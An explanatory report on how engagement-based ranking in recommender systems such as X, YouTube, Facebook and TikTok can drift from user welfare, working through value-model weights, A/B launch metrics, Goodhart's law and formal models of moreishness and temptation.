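# How engagement-optimising recommender systems drift from user welfare, and how far the oversight of algorithmic trading offers a model

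## Recommender systems, engagement and trading algorithms: the basics

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items, such as posts or videos, for each user. These systems fill the main feeds of TikTok, YouTube, Instagram, Facebook and X, and they order items largely by how likely the user is to react to them. Suppose a user opens a short-video app in bed, watches ten more clips than intended, and is annoyed at the lost sleep. The app logs ten extra views, several minutes of watch time and perhaps a like or two, but it doesn't log the annoyance. The session therefore counts as a success by the platform's measures, and the feed will show the user similar clips the next day.

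Meinhardt, Dragic and colleagues (2026), in *Can't Stop*, link infinite scrolling to prolonged use and later regret, and spent a week testing ways to interrupt it with 104 people on four short-video platforms. Ahmed, Enkmann and colleagues (2026), in *Before You Scroll Again*, asked 21 people, most of them undergraduates, about 1,445 social media sessions. Regret was about twice as strongly associated with the gap between intended and actual time as with session length (coefficients of 0.76 and 0.36). When the model included both, the coefficient for length fell to 0.18. The sample is small, and participants reported both the gap and the regret themselves, so a bad mood could have affected both answers. But an earlier study of 86,402 app sessions, which Ahmed and colleagues cite, found that length predicted neither how meaningful nor how problematic a session felt. Time spent is therefore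 not enough to identify which sessions users regret.

### How a feed is made

Most large recommender systems share a basic design, which Stray, Halevy and colleagues (2022) describe in *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, partly from their own experience of running such systems. A platform may hold billions of items, too many to examine each time someone opens the app. After moderation removes items that break the platform's rules, a fast, rough filter called candidate selection cuts the pool to between a few hundred and a few thousand. On X, candidate selection yields about 1,700 posts, according to *A Code-Level Audit of X* by Bekavac and Mayer (2026), who traced the code the company published in 2025. Some of those posts come from accounts the user follows, and about 35 other sources supply posts from accounts the user does not follow.

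For every candidate, a machine-learning model then estimates the chance that the user will take each of several actions. X's model makes 15 such estimates, including for likes, replies and reposts. As the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* explains, the model bases its estimates on how similar users responded to similar posts in the past. It does not use a general theory of what makes a post good.

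The next step turns the estimates into a single score. The usual form is a weighted sum:

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Each p is the predicted probability of one action, and each w is the weight the platform gives that action. Engineers call the whole formula a value model. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) distinguishes the probabilities, which are forecasts that data can prove wrong, from the weights, which are the platform's judgement of what each action is worth. With invented weights of 1 for a like and 4 for a reply, a holiday photo with a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply scores 0.14. A provocative claim with a 4% chance of each scores 0.20 and ranks above the photo, although the user is less than half as likely to like it.

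The system then sorts items mostly by score, with some adjustments. X drops posts more than 48 hours old, scales down the scores of posts from accounts the user does not follow, and mixes the ranked posts with advertisements. Many systems also compare the top items with one another so that a single author or topic does not fill the screen.

Engineers constantly propose changes to all of this, and the platform uses A/B tests to decide which ones to release. In an A/B test, the platform splits users at random, gives one group the old version and the other the new one, and compares what the groups do. Because the split is random, any difference too large to be luck comes from the change. The platform bases its decision on a launch metric, which Kohavi, Deng and colleagues (2012) call the Overall Evaluation Criterion in *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments*. In their opening example, a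 team tested six designs for a property-search box on a Microsoft site, judged them by revenue per user, and found one that raised revenue by almost 10%. Companies need such tests because their staff are bad at predicting which changes will work. At Microsoft, only a third of the ideas tested improved the metric they were meant to improve.

The practice has changed little in outline since then. *Gryphon* (2026), a paper on a music app, describes a seven-day test with total listening time as the main engagement measure. But AI agents can now propose the variants to be tested. In the production system that *AgenticRecTune* (2026) describes, agents suggest new settings for the ranking formula, and A/B tests compare those settings with the ones already in use.

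Platforms use engagement, meaning recorded behaviour such as clicks, likes, replies, shares and watch time, both to rank the items each person sees and to choose between versions of the whole system over months and years. Both uses can favour a change that raises watch time by keeping people up late.

### Proxies, preferences and welfare

User welfare here means how well off the user is by the user's own considered judgement. Every ranking formula uses a proxy objective instead of user welfare itself. A proxy objective is a measurable quantity that a system optimises in place of the goal its designers or users care about. Misspecification is a mismatch between the objective as written and that goal, such that improving one can worsen the other.

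Kohavi and colleagues describe a bug in an experiment on Bing, Microsoft's search engine, that gave users very poor results. Searches per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%, because people had to search again to find what they wanted and the advertisements looked better beside bad results. Bing's executives were tracking its share of all searches and its revenue per search as long-term goals, so judging the test by those measures alone would have favoured keeping the bug. Kohavi and colleagues recommended counting sessions per user instead, reasoning that satisfied people come back. That is still a proxy, since people also come back out of habit, but making the search results worse is much less likely to raise it.

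The use of behaviour as a proxy rests on the economic idea of revealed preference, the inference that people want what they are seen to choose. Stated preference is what people say they want when asked. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, treat engagement-based ranking as an attempt to satisfy revealed preferences. They measured stated preferences by asking Twitter users, for each tweet, whether they wanted to see more like it.

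What people choose and what they want on reflection can differ. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, imagine a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. A host who trusts revealed preference refills the bowl, but the guest may be hoping that someone will move it out of reach. If the bowl held salad, refilling it would probably be right. Kleinberg and colleagues count the guest's reflective preferences as the actual ones, and the definition of welfare above follows them. That choice is open to dispute, because someone who enjoys an hour of silly videos is not obviously making a mistake, and people may give survey answers that flatter them.

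### Goodhart's law

Engagement is a reasonable proxy for user welfare. People mostly click on things that interest them, and across all the items on a platform, the better ones probably attract more use. Problems arise when a system optimises for engagement. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that a regularity seen in data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave Goodhart's law its familiar wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

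Selection alone explains part of this drift. Suppose a thousand videos each have a watch time that depends partly on how much viewers value them and partly on other things, such as a cliffhanger before every cut. Across all thousand, watch time and value tend to rise together. But if only the ten with the longest watch time are kept, a video can make the list either because viewers value it highly or because the other things are extreme. The stricter the selection, the more likely it is that a video got in the second way.

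El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, express this mathematically by writing the measure as M = G + ξ, where G is the goal and ξ is the error. They ask what happens to G among the options with the highest M. The answer depends on how often very large errors occur. If the goal and the errors both follow normal distributions, the link between M and G among the top options weakens extremely slowly, and choosing by M still helps. If G has an upper limit and the errors follow a power law, in which huge values are rare but not negligible, the expected value of G first rises with stricter selection and then drops sharply towards what a random choice would give. Optimising the measure also remains useful where the goal has more extreme values than the error, a case that is benign in the vocabulary of *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025).

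El-Mhamdi and Hoang's rough rule for heavy-tailed errors is that, even with a correlation of 0.99 between measure and goal, it is risky to select more narrowly than the top 14%. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of about 0.99995. A feed that shows ten posts out of 1,700 candidates selects the top 0.6%. Whether engagement has heavy-tailed errors is an empirical question, and this part of the analysis also assumes that the errors are independent of the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) drop that assumption in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*. They find that dependence makes no essential difference when extreme values are rare in both goal and error, and they construct a case with heavy-tailed errors in which over-optimisation does harm.

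Selection is only part of the problem, because people also respond to the system. Before 2012, YouTube ranked videos by how often people clicked on them. Uploaders learned to attract clicks with lurid thumbnails, so clicks became a worse sign of a good video, and YouTube switched to ranking by watch time.

The feed can also change its viewers. In a small simulation, El-Mhamdi and Hoang let an algorithm adjust its recommendations over 100 rounds to a user whose tastes drift towards whatever it has already shown. The test used to choose the algorithm underestimates that drift. Across 100,000 versions of the algorithm, the test score and the true score had a correlation of 0.8. Yet the version with the best test score had a true score of only 986, while the best true score available was 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang warn against treating such a simple model as compelling evidence about real platforms,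 but it does show that choosing the version with the best test score can give a very poor result even when the two scores are strongly correlated.

### Why platforms use engagement anyway

A company may want contented users who return for years, but that goal does not help it choose which post to show someone next. Engagement data does, because users respond immediately to every post they see, even if only by scrolling past. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay estimates that someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years leaves records of more than half a million videos. The system needs that much data because individuals are hard to predict. Users engage with fewer than 1% of the posts recommended to them on most platforms, and with a little over 5% on TikTok.

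Companies also have a financial reason to optimise for engagement. A separate essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute observes that they tune their feeds for session length, engagement and return visits because these represent the attention they can sell to advertisers. Advertising is only part of the explanation. Subscription services need to keep their subscribers, and Stray and colleagues note that current designs struggle with long-term outcomes such as retention. Kleinberg and colleagues argue that even a platform that aimed only to make its users happy would go wrong if it took their behaviour to show their preferences.

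By contrast, there is almost no data on users' welfare unless someone asks them about it. Ahmed and colleagues gave each participant a $60 gift card for a week of surveys and collected answers about 1,445 sessions. The TikTok user in the estimate above generates more than 300 times as many records without answering any questions. A/B tests often run for days or weeks, so they can easily miss regret that builds up over a year. *Novelty and Primacy* (2021), a paper on estimating long-term effects, deals with changes whose effect shifts as users get used to them.

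### The trading terms

In algorithmic trading, a computer sets at least one parameter of an order, such as its price, size or timing. An order is an instruction to buy or sell a given quantity of something, often with a limit on the price. Most private investors send orders through a broker, a firm that arranges trades for clients. The broker may pass the orders to an exchange, which matches buyers with sellers. Orders that the exchange cannot match immediately wait in its order book, a list of unfilled orders sorted by price.

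Suppose the highest price any waiting buyer offers for a share is £10.00, and the lowest any waiting seller will accept is £10.02. These two prices are the best bid and the best offer. The mid-price, halfway between them, is £10.01, and the 2p gap is the spread. If the exchange allows prices to move only in steps of 1p, the tick is 1p and the spread is two ticks wide. Traders usually state costs in basis points (hundredths of one per cent), and this spread is about 20 basis points. An investor who buys 100 shares immediately pays £1,002, which is £1, or about 10 basis points, more than the shares are worth at the mid-price.

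The seller is often a market maker, a firm that keeps both a bid and an offer in the book and hopes to earn the spread by buying at the bid and selling at the offer. It can lose money when its prices are out of date. If news lifts the share's value to £10.05 and a faster trader buys at £10.02 before the market maker can cancel its offer, the market maker loses 3p a share. It may then widen its spread to cover such losses, so the next ordinary investor pays more, but the fast trader's algorithm takes account only of its own profit.

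Recommender systems and trading algorithms are comparable because both are fast, automated systems that pursue a measurable target, engagement or trading profit, and can cause harm that the target leaves out. Recommender systems harm the users they are supposed to serve, while trading algorithms harm strangers on the other side of the trade. El-Mhamdi and Hoang point to finance for a related reason. Researchers in finance have long studied market impact, the way a trade moves the market in which it takes place, and a feed likewise changes the people whose behaviour it predicts. Harm in finance can also often be measured in basis points, and financial regulators already require firms to test trading algorithms before using them.

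## Writing down what a ranking system optimises

Before anyone can judge whether a ranking system harms its users, they need to know what it optimises. For most large feeds, the place to start is the value model. Written out for one user and one post, it is:

score(user, post) = Σₐ wₐ × P(a | user, post)

Here a stands for each action the model predicts, such as liking, replying or reporting. Weights can be negative, so a high predicted chance of a report lowers a post's score. Some terms use a predicted amount, such as seconds of viewing, instead of a probability.

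### Four layers of objective

The formula covers only part of what the platform is aiming at. Companies set goals in four layers, which can differ from one another.

The lowest layer is the training target, the recorded behaviour the model learns to predict. The ranking weights are the next layer up, followed by the launch metric used in A/B tests and then the business goal, usually revenue or growth.

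The launch metric is easy to miss because it need not appear in the ranking code. Suppose engineers try a hundred sets of weights and release whichever keeps people in the app longest. The winning formula might have no term for time but a high weight on replies, because people who reply tend to stay and wait for an answer. An auditor who read only the weights would conclude that the company valued conversation, when it had chosen the weights that kept people in the app longest.

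Twitter's notes on the weights it published in 2023 describe a process that could work this way. Engineers originally set the weights so that each action contributed about equally to the average score, then adjusted them periodically to improve "platform metrics", which the notes didn't name. Milli and colleagues cite internal A/B tests in which Twitter's engagement-based ranking made people spend more time on the platform than a reverse-chronological feed of posts from followed accounts did. So Twitter measured time spent, but that doesn't prove that time spent decided which changes it released.

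### YouTube, Facebook and TikTok

YouTube's switch from clicks to watch time shows that the metric used to judge a change can determine whether it is kept. The company began to favour watch time in suggested videos in March 2012 and in search that October. Cristos Goodrow, a vice president of engineering at YouTube, later wrote that views immediately fell by 20%. A team that judged the change by views would have cancelled it. YouTube kept it, and its leaders adopted a company-wide goal of a billion hours of viewing a day by the end of 2016.

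By then the other layers had followed. In a 2016 paper, the Google engineers Paul Covington, Jay Adams and Emre Sargin described a ranking model that learned from clicks but weighted each click by how long the person then watched. Its output approximated the expected watch time from showing a video. The team kept adjusting the final formula in response to live A/B tests. YouTube has since added other signals, including survey answers.

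In January 2018, Facebook said that its News Feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", such as conversations between friends, over passive viewing. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, said he expected time on Facebook and some measures of engagement to go down. The point values it used to rank posts became public in September 2021, when the Wall Street Journal reported on internal documents. A like earned 1 point, a reaction emoji or a reshare without text earned 5, and a significant comment earned 30. Multipliers then adjusted the points according to how the people involved were connected.

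Facebook also used these points to measure how well the change was working. This success measure is close to the ranking weights, but it counts interactions that took place, while a ranker uses predictions. If the model overestimates how many comments a certain kind of post will attract, the feed will favour those posts without producing the predicted comments.

Most of what outsiders know about how TikTok ranks videos comes from a New York Times report of December 2021, based on an internal document. As Milli and colleagues summarise the reporting, TikTok predicted how long users would watch a video and whether they would like it or comment on it. The newspaper printed a rough formula in which each prediction had its own multiplier, but not the values of the multipliers. The document gave more detail about the higher layers. TikTok wanted more daily users, so it optimised for return visits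 and time spent. The public therefore learned TikTok's goals but not its weights, whereas it now knows X's weights but not its goals.

### X's published weights

Twitter, as X was then called, released much of its recommender code on 31 March 2023. The weights were in a readme file in a companion repository. CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, observed that the release omitted or abstracted key parameters, the list of model inputs and the trained model. A 2025 update added Grok, a large language model, to moderation and ranking. Bekavac and Mayer traced this updated version.

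X has since replaced that system. It published new code on 20 January 2026, and its owner, Elon Musk, promised to do so again every four weeks (PPC Land, 2026). According to the readme (xAI, *X For You Feed Algorithm*), a single Grok-based model now ranks everything, though the final score is still a weighted combination of predicted actions. In May xAI added a version of the pipeline that outsiders can run from end to end.

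The working weights followed on 13 August 2026. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026), an article on a Russian security news site, lists many of them. The trade publication Social Media Today lists the positive weights from 2023. The table compares some weights from the two lists.

| Action | Weight in 2023 | Weight in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Repost | 1 | 1 |
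| Reply | 13.5 | 5 |
| Follow the author | none | 4 |
| Copy the link to share it | none | 20 |
| Report the post | −369 | −234 |

The 2023 formula weighted only ten actions. Its largest positive weight, 75, went to a reply that the post's author then engaged with, and was 150 times the weight of a like. The current model makes about sixty predictions for each post, according to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an online walkthrough of the August code.

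People soon misread these numbers as meaning that one report cancels out 468 likes, because 234 divided by 0.5 is 468. The next day X added a note to the code explaining that the weights multiply the chance that a particular viewer will act, not the number of likes or reports a post has already collected. X also stated that the average predicted chance of a report is more than a thousand times lower than that of a like. On those figures, the report term is on average less than half the size of the like term, because 234 divided by 1,000 is 0.234, which is less than half of 0.5.

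Conversely, a tiny weight can make a term look less important than it is. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* found a weight of 0.004 for each predicted second of viewing. If the seconds enter the formula unscaled, a post with a predicted viewing time of ten seconds gains 0.04, as much as it would from an 8% chance of a like. The order of a feed depends on how much each weighted term varies between candidate posts, so an assessor needs a sample of the predictions as well as the weights to work out which actions drive the ranking.

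The training target also depends on a condition that readers can't infer from the weight of −234. Antipov reports that X counts a negative action in ranking only if the person came across the post in the home feed. If members of a group chat share a link to a post and all report it, their reports shouldn't affect its ranking in the same way as reports from the home feed.

### Ranking two posts

Suppose a user follows two people, and each has just posted something. One has shared a photo of a new puppy, which the model gives a 20% chance of a like and a 0.5% chance of a reply. The other asks whether the town should close its high street to cars, and that post has a 5% chance of a like and a 1.5% chance of a reply. These probabilities are invented, but the weights are X's from August 2026. Leaving out all other actions, the scores are:

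Photo: 0.5 × 0.20 + 5 × 0.005 = 0.125

Question: 0.5 × 0.05 + 5 × 0.015 = 0.100

The photo ranks first. However, X adds a bonus of 15 to the reply weight for original posts when the user and the author follow each other. If both authors follow this user back, the reply weight goes from 5 to 20:

Photo: 0.5 × 0.20 + 20 × 0.005 = 0.200

Question: 0.5 × 0.05 + 20 × 0.015 = 0.325

Now the question ranks first, although the posts and predictions haven't changed. The order flips once the reply weight passes 7.5. Twitter's 2023 reply weight was 13.5, so on these two actions alone, its formula would also have put the question first.

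The other terms can matter as much. With the reply weight at 20, the photo would regain first place if the question also had more than roughly a 1 in 1,900 chance of being reported. With the weight back at 5, the question would overtake the photo if the model predicted that it would hold the user's attention for ten seconds longer, again assuming the seconds enter the formula unscaled.

### What happens after the sum

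X then adjusts the scores in several ways, which *A Like Is Worth 0.5* lists in order. If the negative terms outweigh the positive ones, the system compresses the score into a narrow band just above zero, so the post ranks below every post with a better balance of the two. The system can also lift one little-seen post by an author with fewer than 1,000 followers to around 15th or 16th place.

The system then lowers the score of each post after an author's first in the feed. It multiplies the second post's score by 0.625 and the third's by 0.4375, and the multiplier keeps falling towards a floor of 0.25. In the example with the higher reply weight, if the question were its author's third post in the feed, its score would drop from 0.325 to 0.142 and the photo would rank above it again.

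Posts from accounts the user doesn't follow lose a quarter of their score, as do replies and reposts from accounts the user does follow. The rule is usually described as a penalty on strangers' posts, which makes its effect on followed accounts hard to guess. A final step reorders the top posts to keep similar ones apart.

An assessor who calculated every score correctly could still get the order of the feed wrong, because the system can remove or move posts after scoring them. It selects 50 posts to show 35, since a separate set of visibility rules may remove some after ranking. These rules include 26 checks that apply only when the user does not follow the author. The system may also move ordinary posts to keep advertisements next to suitable content.

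### Tracing the objective through code

X's 2025 release ran to about 615,000 lines of code, too many to read from start to finish, so Bekavac and Mayer worked backwards from the code that assembles the feed. They used the company's public statements only to decide which components to look for. They traced each component back to whatever supplies its data and noted every point where this led outside the published files.

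An important step was to check whether the live system could reach a given piece of code, because the 2025 release still contained unused parts of the 2023 system. Those parts included 36 references to missing settings, and without the check each would have looked like something X was withholding.

Bekavac and Mayer sorted the live components by how much an outsider can learn about them:

- **Fully inspectable:** both the logic and the numbers are there. An example is the formula that puts X's reputation score on a scale from 0 to 100.
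- **Parameter-dependent:** the logic is visible, but the live system may use different numbers. The discount on posts from strangers had a default of 0.75 in the code, which X could override.
- **Interface only:** the code calls on an outside service or a private model and uses the answer. Grok's annotations of posts worked this way.
- **Opaque:** only a name appears, as with an internal table of "evergreen" content.

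They found 13 gaps on the live path. The components that decide which posts to filter out and how to rank the rest fell into the two least inspectable classes. The August 2026 release is a clear improvement because it includes the ranking weights, the code that trains the model and much of the filtering system. In remarks to TechCrunch that Slashdot quoted, X's vice president of product, Keith Coleman, said that people can even run the ranker outside the company.

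### What disclosure leaves out

An outsider can run the ranker but can't reproduce someone's feed with it, because the release omits the live model's trained parameters, the numbers that turn a user's history into predictions. (Engineers call these weights too, so a headline about X publishing its weights can mean either kind.) X supplied synthetic data and scaled-down settings for experiments. An outsider can use these to see how the parts of the system fit together, but not to find out whether the real model gives a certain angry post a 1% or a 3% chance of a reply from a certain user. In the example above, a difference of that size would easily decide the order.

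The training data may matter even more. The Knight First Amendment Institute wrote in its analysis of the 2023 release that two models trained on the same data with different algorithms will generally behave more alike than two trained on different data with the same algorithm. The model learns its patterns of behaviour from the data, so two platforms could publish identical code and weights and still show people very different things if their training data differed.

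X also blanked out some of the cut-offs its moderation models use, and left out the prompts for the language model that labels posts. Companies have a good reason for some of this secrecy, since spammers would read the same files. Bekavac and Mayer point out that outsiders also have no way to confirm that a company runs the code it publishes. Partial code is still useful. A year after the racist riots in the UK, Amnesty International (2025) based a technical assessment on X's public code.

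The experiments are the most serious omission for anyone trying to establish the objective. The weights came from earlier tests, but a list of weights doesn't show which alternatives the company tried, which metric decided between them, or what happened to the other measures. More than one formula may also be in use at any given time. Antipov notes that some settings that help small authors depend on the user's experimental group.

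Comparing releases partly solves this problem. Between 2023 and August 2026, the weight on a reply fell from 13.5 to 5, while the weight on a like stayed at 0.5. X may have found that optimising for replies hurt a measure it valued more, but it also replaced the model between the releases. If the new model predicts higher chances of a reply, a weight of 5 could have as much influence as 13.5 had before. X's test records or the average predictions from the two models would settle the question.

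## Why engagement can rise while user welfare falls

If a platform changes its feed and an A/B test shows 40% longer sessions, an assessor with the full ranking formula and all the test records still would not know whether users were better off. Users may have enjoyed the feed more, or they may have found it harder to stop. Kleinberg and colleagues built a small mathematical model in which either explanation can produce the same average session length.

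### The model step by step

In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, a user scrolls through a stream of items, and after each one, either system 1, which acts on impulse, or system 2, which thinks ahead, determines whether the user continues. System 1 reacts first. If the item makes system 1 want more, the user takes the next item without considering whether to leave. Otherwise, system 2 decides. "Utility" in the model means utility to system 2.

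Four numbers describe the feed and the user:

- v is the average value of an item to system 2 while the user is still interested.
- W is what the user would get from doing something else for as long as one item takes.
- q is the chance, after each item, that the user's interest lasts for another.
- p is moreishness, the chance that an item makes the user take the next one on impulse.

A session begins with items the user wants. The user wants the first for certain, the second with probability q, the third with probability q², and so on. The expected number of wanted items is therefore 1 + q + q² + … = 1/(1 − q). Each is worth v but takes time worth W, so together they contribute (v − W)/(1 − q) on average.

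Then the user's interest runs out. If the last item hasn't hooked system 1, the user leaves at once. With probability p it has, and the user takes an unwanted item, which may lead to another. The expected number of unwanted items is p + p² + …, or p/(1 − p). They are worth nothing to system 2, and each still costs W. Adding the wanted and unwanted items gives:

expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

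expected utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

System 2 also decides whether to open the app, based on how sessions usually turn out. If the expected utility is negative, the user stays away, and both session length and utility are zero.

### Two sessions of 14 items

With v = 1.5, W = 1 and q = 0.9, the user wants ten items on average, gains 0.5 from each and loses 1 from every unwanted item. In the first three rows of the table, p increases while everything else stays fixed. In the last row, p stays at zero and q increases instead.

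| p (moreishness) | q (lasting interest) | Expected items | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
| 5/6 | 0.9 | 15 | 0 |
| 0 | 13/14 | 14 | 7 |

Raising p to 0.8 adds four unwanted items, so the session grows to 14 items and utility falls to 1. At p = 5/6 there are five unwanted items, and utility falls to zero. If p goes any higher, the user quits, and session length drops from 15 items to zero.

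Each increase in p up to that point would look like a success in a test of session length. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if the platform can change only moreishness, the feed with the longest sessions always leaves the user with a utility of zero. The platform would see engagement climb steadily until the user went "cold turkey". Kleinberg and colleagues observe that people who announce they are deleting their accounts are often among the heaviest users.

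In the last row, the platform has found content that holds the user's interest for longer. The session again averages 14 items, but utility is 7. Both changes made sessions 40% longer, so average session length doesn't show that this one increased the user's original benefit by two-fifths while the other reduced it by four-fifths.

The loss in the model comes from the overrun, p/(1 − p), not the total length. This fits what Ahmed and colleagues found about regret.

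### A platform that means well

In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, the platform is benevolent and has no interest in selling its users' attention. It goes wrong because it can't observe their utility and treats session length as a sign of it. They point out that an altruistic outsider who wrote a browser plug-in to re-rank the feed would face the same problem with the same data. Replacing advertising with subscriptions would therefore not be enough to fix the problem.

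Other behavioural data can help, particularly data on who comes back. Suppose half of the users are as described above, with W = 1, and the other half have slightly better things to do, with W = 1.1. At p = 0 both groups use the app and take ten items per session. At p = 0.8 the second group's expected utility is 4 − 4.4 = −0.4, so it leaves. Average session length among the remaining users has risen from 10 to 14, but the total number of items consumed has fallen by 30%. A team that looked only at completed sessions would report an improvement. The sessions-per-user measure that Kohavi and colleagues recommended for Bing would have revealed the loss.

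### When longer sessions do help

Moreishness isn't always bad for the user, because the qualities that make a video hard to leave often make it more enjoyable too. Kleinberg and colleagues model this by letting value rise with moreishness. For example, if W stays at 1 and q at 0.9, but v = 1.5 + 0.4p, the items get a little better as moreishness increases.

At p = 0, the session is 10 items long and utility is 5, as before. At p = 0.5, the session is 11 items long and utility has risen to 6, because the better items outweigh the one unwanted item. As p rises further, utility falls while sessions keep getting longer. At p = 0.8, the session is 14 items long and utility is 4.2. Session length peaks at about 18.6 items, when p is close to 0.9, and by then utility has fallen to zero.

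A platform that began at p = 0 and tested small steps would at first raise utility by following engagement, but it could not tell from session length when it had passed the point where utility was highest. If the content improved less, with each unit of moreishness adding less than 0.1 to v, utility would fall from the first step.

The most engaging feed can differ from the best feed for the user even when nobody acts on impulse. Suppose a user wants to learn to fix a bicycle. A set of concise tutorials has v = 2 and q = 0.8, which gives five items and a utility of 5. A padded series has v = 1.3 and q = 0.9, which gives ten items and a utility of 3. The user isn't hooked on the padded series, but takes longer to get what they came for. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that the two feeds can differ only if the most engaging one is more moreish than the best one, or holds interest for longer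 with items that are worth less.

They also give a condition under which engagement is safe to follow. If no available content has moreishness above a, and the value of all content lies within b of some typical value v₀, then maximising engagement costs the user at most

2b × T + a(v₀ + b)/(1 − a)

where T is the session length of the feed that is best for the user. With a = 0.05, b = 0.02, v₀ = 1.5 and T = 10, the loss is at most 0.48, about a tenth of the utility. But with b = 0.2, the first term alone is 4, and the guarantee is nearly worthless. Even where moreishness is low, engagement is a safe guide only if the items are of similar value, and the permitted loss grows with the length of the session.

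Design choices can change p as well. In an extension of the model, the user picks the next video from several thumbnails, any of which may trigger an impulsive click. If each has a 10% chance of doing so, at least one of ten will do so 65% of the time. More options also give system 2 better videos to choose from. In the numerical examples, the number of options that maximises engagement tends to be higher than the number best for the user. Kleinberg and colleagues also construct a case where the engagement-maximising number is lower, because a user with more options leaves sooner to avoid getting drawn in.

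### Assumptions and limits

The model leaves out a lot. It assumes that every item comes from the same distribution, whereas a real feed adapts to what the user has just watched. It also assumes that interest ends abruptly. Kleinberg and colleagues solve another version in which the value of items fades gradually, and the user behaves in much the same way.

A stronger assumption is that users correctly predict how much they will get from a visit and can decline it. This limits the harm in the model, because expected utility can never fall below zero. Real people misjudge how long they will stay, and a clip embedded in a friend's message can start a session without a system 2 decision. The model also treats W as fixed, although W may fall if a user's friends all spend their evenings on the app.

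The model also assumes that the user's tastes don't change. Economic models of addiction include the effect of past use on the benefit of future use, but this one doesn't, so calling content "moreish" here is a weaker claim than calling it "addictive". Finally, nobody has supplied values of p and q for a real platform. The model proves that engagement and welfare can diverge even when the platform has good intentions, but it doesn't show how often they do.

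### Temptation when choosing what to watch

Kleinberg and colleagues ask how long a user stays. Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2024), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, ask what the user picks. Each item has an enrichment value, which is what the user really wants from it, and a temptation value, which is its immediate pull. The user chooses the option with the highest

choice score = λ × enrichment + (1 − λ) × temptation

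where λ is the weight the user puts on enrichment. The options include whatever the user could be doing off the platform.

Suppose λ = 0.25. A documentary has enrichment 8 and temptation 2, so its choice score is 3.5. The alternative is scrolling through bad news, with enrichment 1, temptation 4 and a score of 3.25. The user watches the documentary. Now the platform adds a prank video with enrichment 2 and temptation 6. Its score is 5, so the user watches that instead and gets enrichment of 2 rather than 8. In this model, adding one sufficiently tempting item can reduce the user's enrichment by any amount, whereas in a standard model an extra recommendation can't hurt because the user can ignore it.

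Recommending only worthy items can also fail, because users may not choose them. One of the researchers ordered *Lawrence of Arabia* by post from Netflix, returned it unwatched four months later, and then saw it on a 15-hour flight. Anwar and colleagues prove that the best policy is to recommend the item with the highest expected enrichment, after allowing for the chance that the user will reject it and do something else. The proof assumes that the platform knows everything except which alternative is available at that moment.

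The right recommendation therefore depends on what else the user could be doing. If the user should be revising for an exam, with enrichment 9 and temptation 1, revision has a choice score of 3. The documentary that helped the first user would draw this one away from revision and leave them worse off. The platform would serve this user better by suggesting something dull, or nothing.

Engagement is a fairly good guide to user welfare in one case. In simulations with 1,000 users and 250 items, Anwar and colleagues found that when the platform's content was generally more enriching and less tempting than the alternatives, ranking by clicks beat ranking by ratings or by enrichment alone, because it kept people away from something worse. Recommending by clicks or ratings mostly kept users from better things when the platform's content was the more tempting and less enriching option. Their own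 method performed best in every scenario they reported. However, the simulated users behaved as the model assumes, and the researchers had to invent the click data for a further test on real film ratings. The model also suits YouTube or Netflix better than X, where seeing a post and consuming it are almost the same thing.

In *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior*, Uğurel and Yabe (2026) apply similar reasoning to outings, where the user pays for the journey even if the restaurant disappoints. They propose recommending a place only if either the chance of a net benefit is high enough or the user is unlikely to lose much compared with the best alternative.

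### What the objective leaves out

Even without temptation, a proxy can fail when it omits something people care about that competes for the same resources as what it measures. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) illustrates this with a recommender system whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Total utility is the sum of these four attributes. Because users' attention and screen space are finite, the squares of the attributes can add up to at most 100.

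Suppose the system starts with a reverse-chronological feed that scores 1 each for revenue and engagement quality, and 7 each for diversity and well-being. Utility, the sum of the four scores, is 16. Diversity and well-being are hard to measure, so the designers tell the system to maximise only the other two. As it shifts resources towards them, it passes through a point where all four attributes are 5 and utility is 20, the highest possible. The proxy, the sum of the two measured attributes, has risen from 2 to 10. The system keeps shifting resources because the proxy can still rise to about 14.1. Reaching that level means reducing diversity and well-being to zero, so utility falls to about 14.1, which is lower than at the start.

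Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if optimisation of a proxy settles at a final state, every attribute the proxy omits ends at its minimum. They also give a condition under which optimisation must do harm. Roughly, pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable, so that no amount of one attribute can make up for an unlimited loss of another. Diminishing returns tend to have this effect. Under this condition, full optimisation brings utility down to any given level or lower, provided an omitted attribute can fall far enough. This holds for any proxy that increases with the attributes it includes and leaves out at least one.

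The result concerns the limit of optimisation, and a real platform may stop well before it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that a proxy can help near the starting point. The proxy must include the attributes that matter most there relative to the resources they use, and the system must not lower the other attributes for no gain. In the example, raising revenue or engagement quality a little takes few resources at first because both are low, and utility rises from 16 to 20. After that point, diversity and well-being matter more, and the designers would need to change the proxy. A metric that suits a new platform can therefore be wrong for it five years later.

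The theorem also requires trade-offs between the attributes. If better moderation improved both well-being and revenue, a platform pursuing revenue could also raise well-being. The risk comes from changes that raise revenue but lower well-being.

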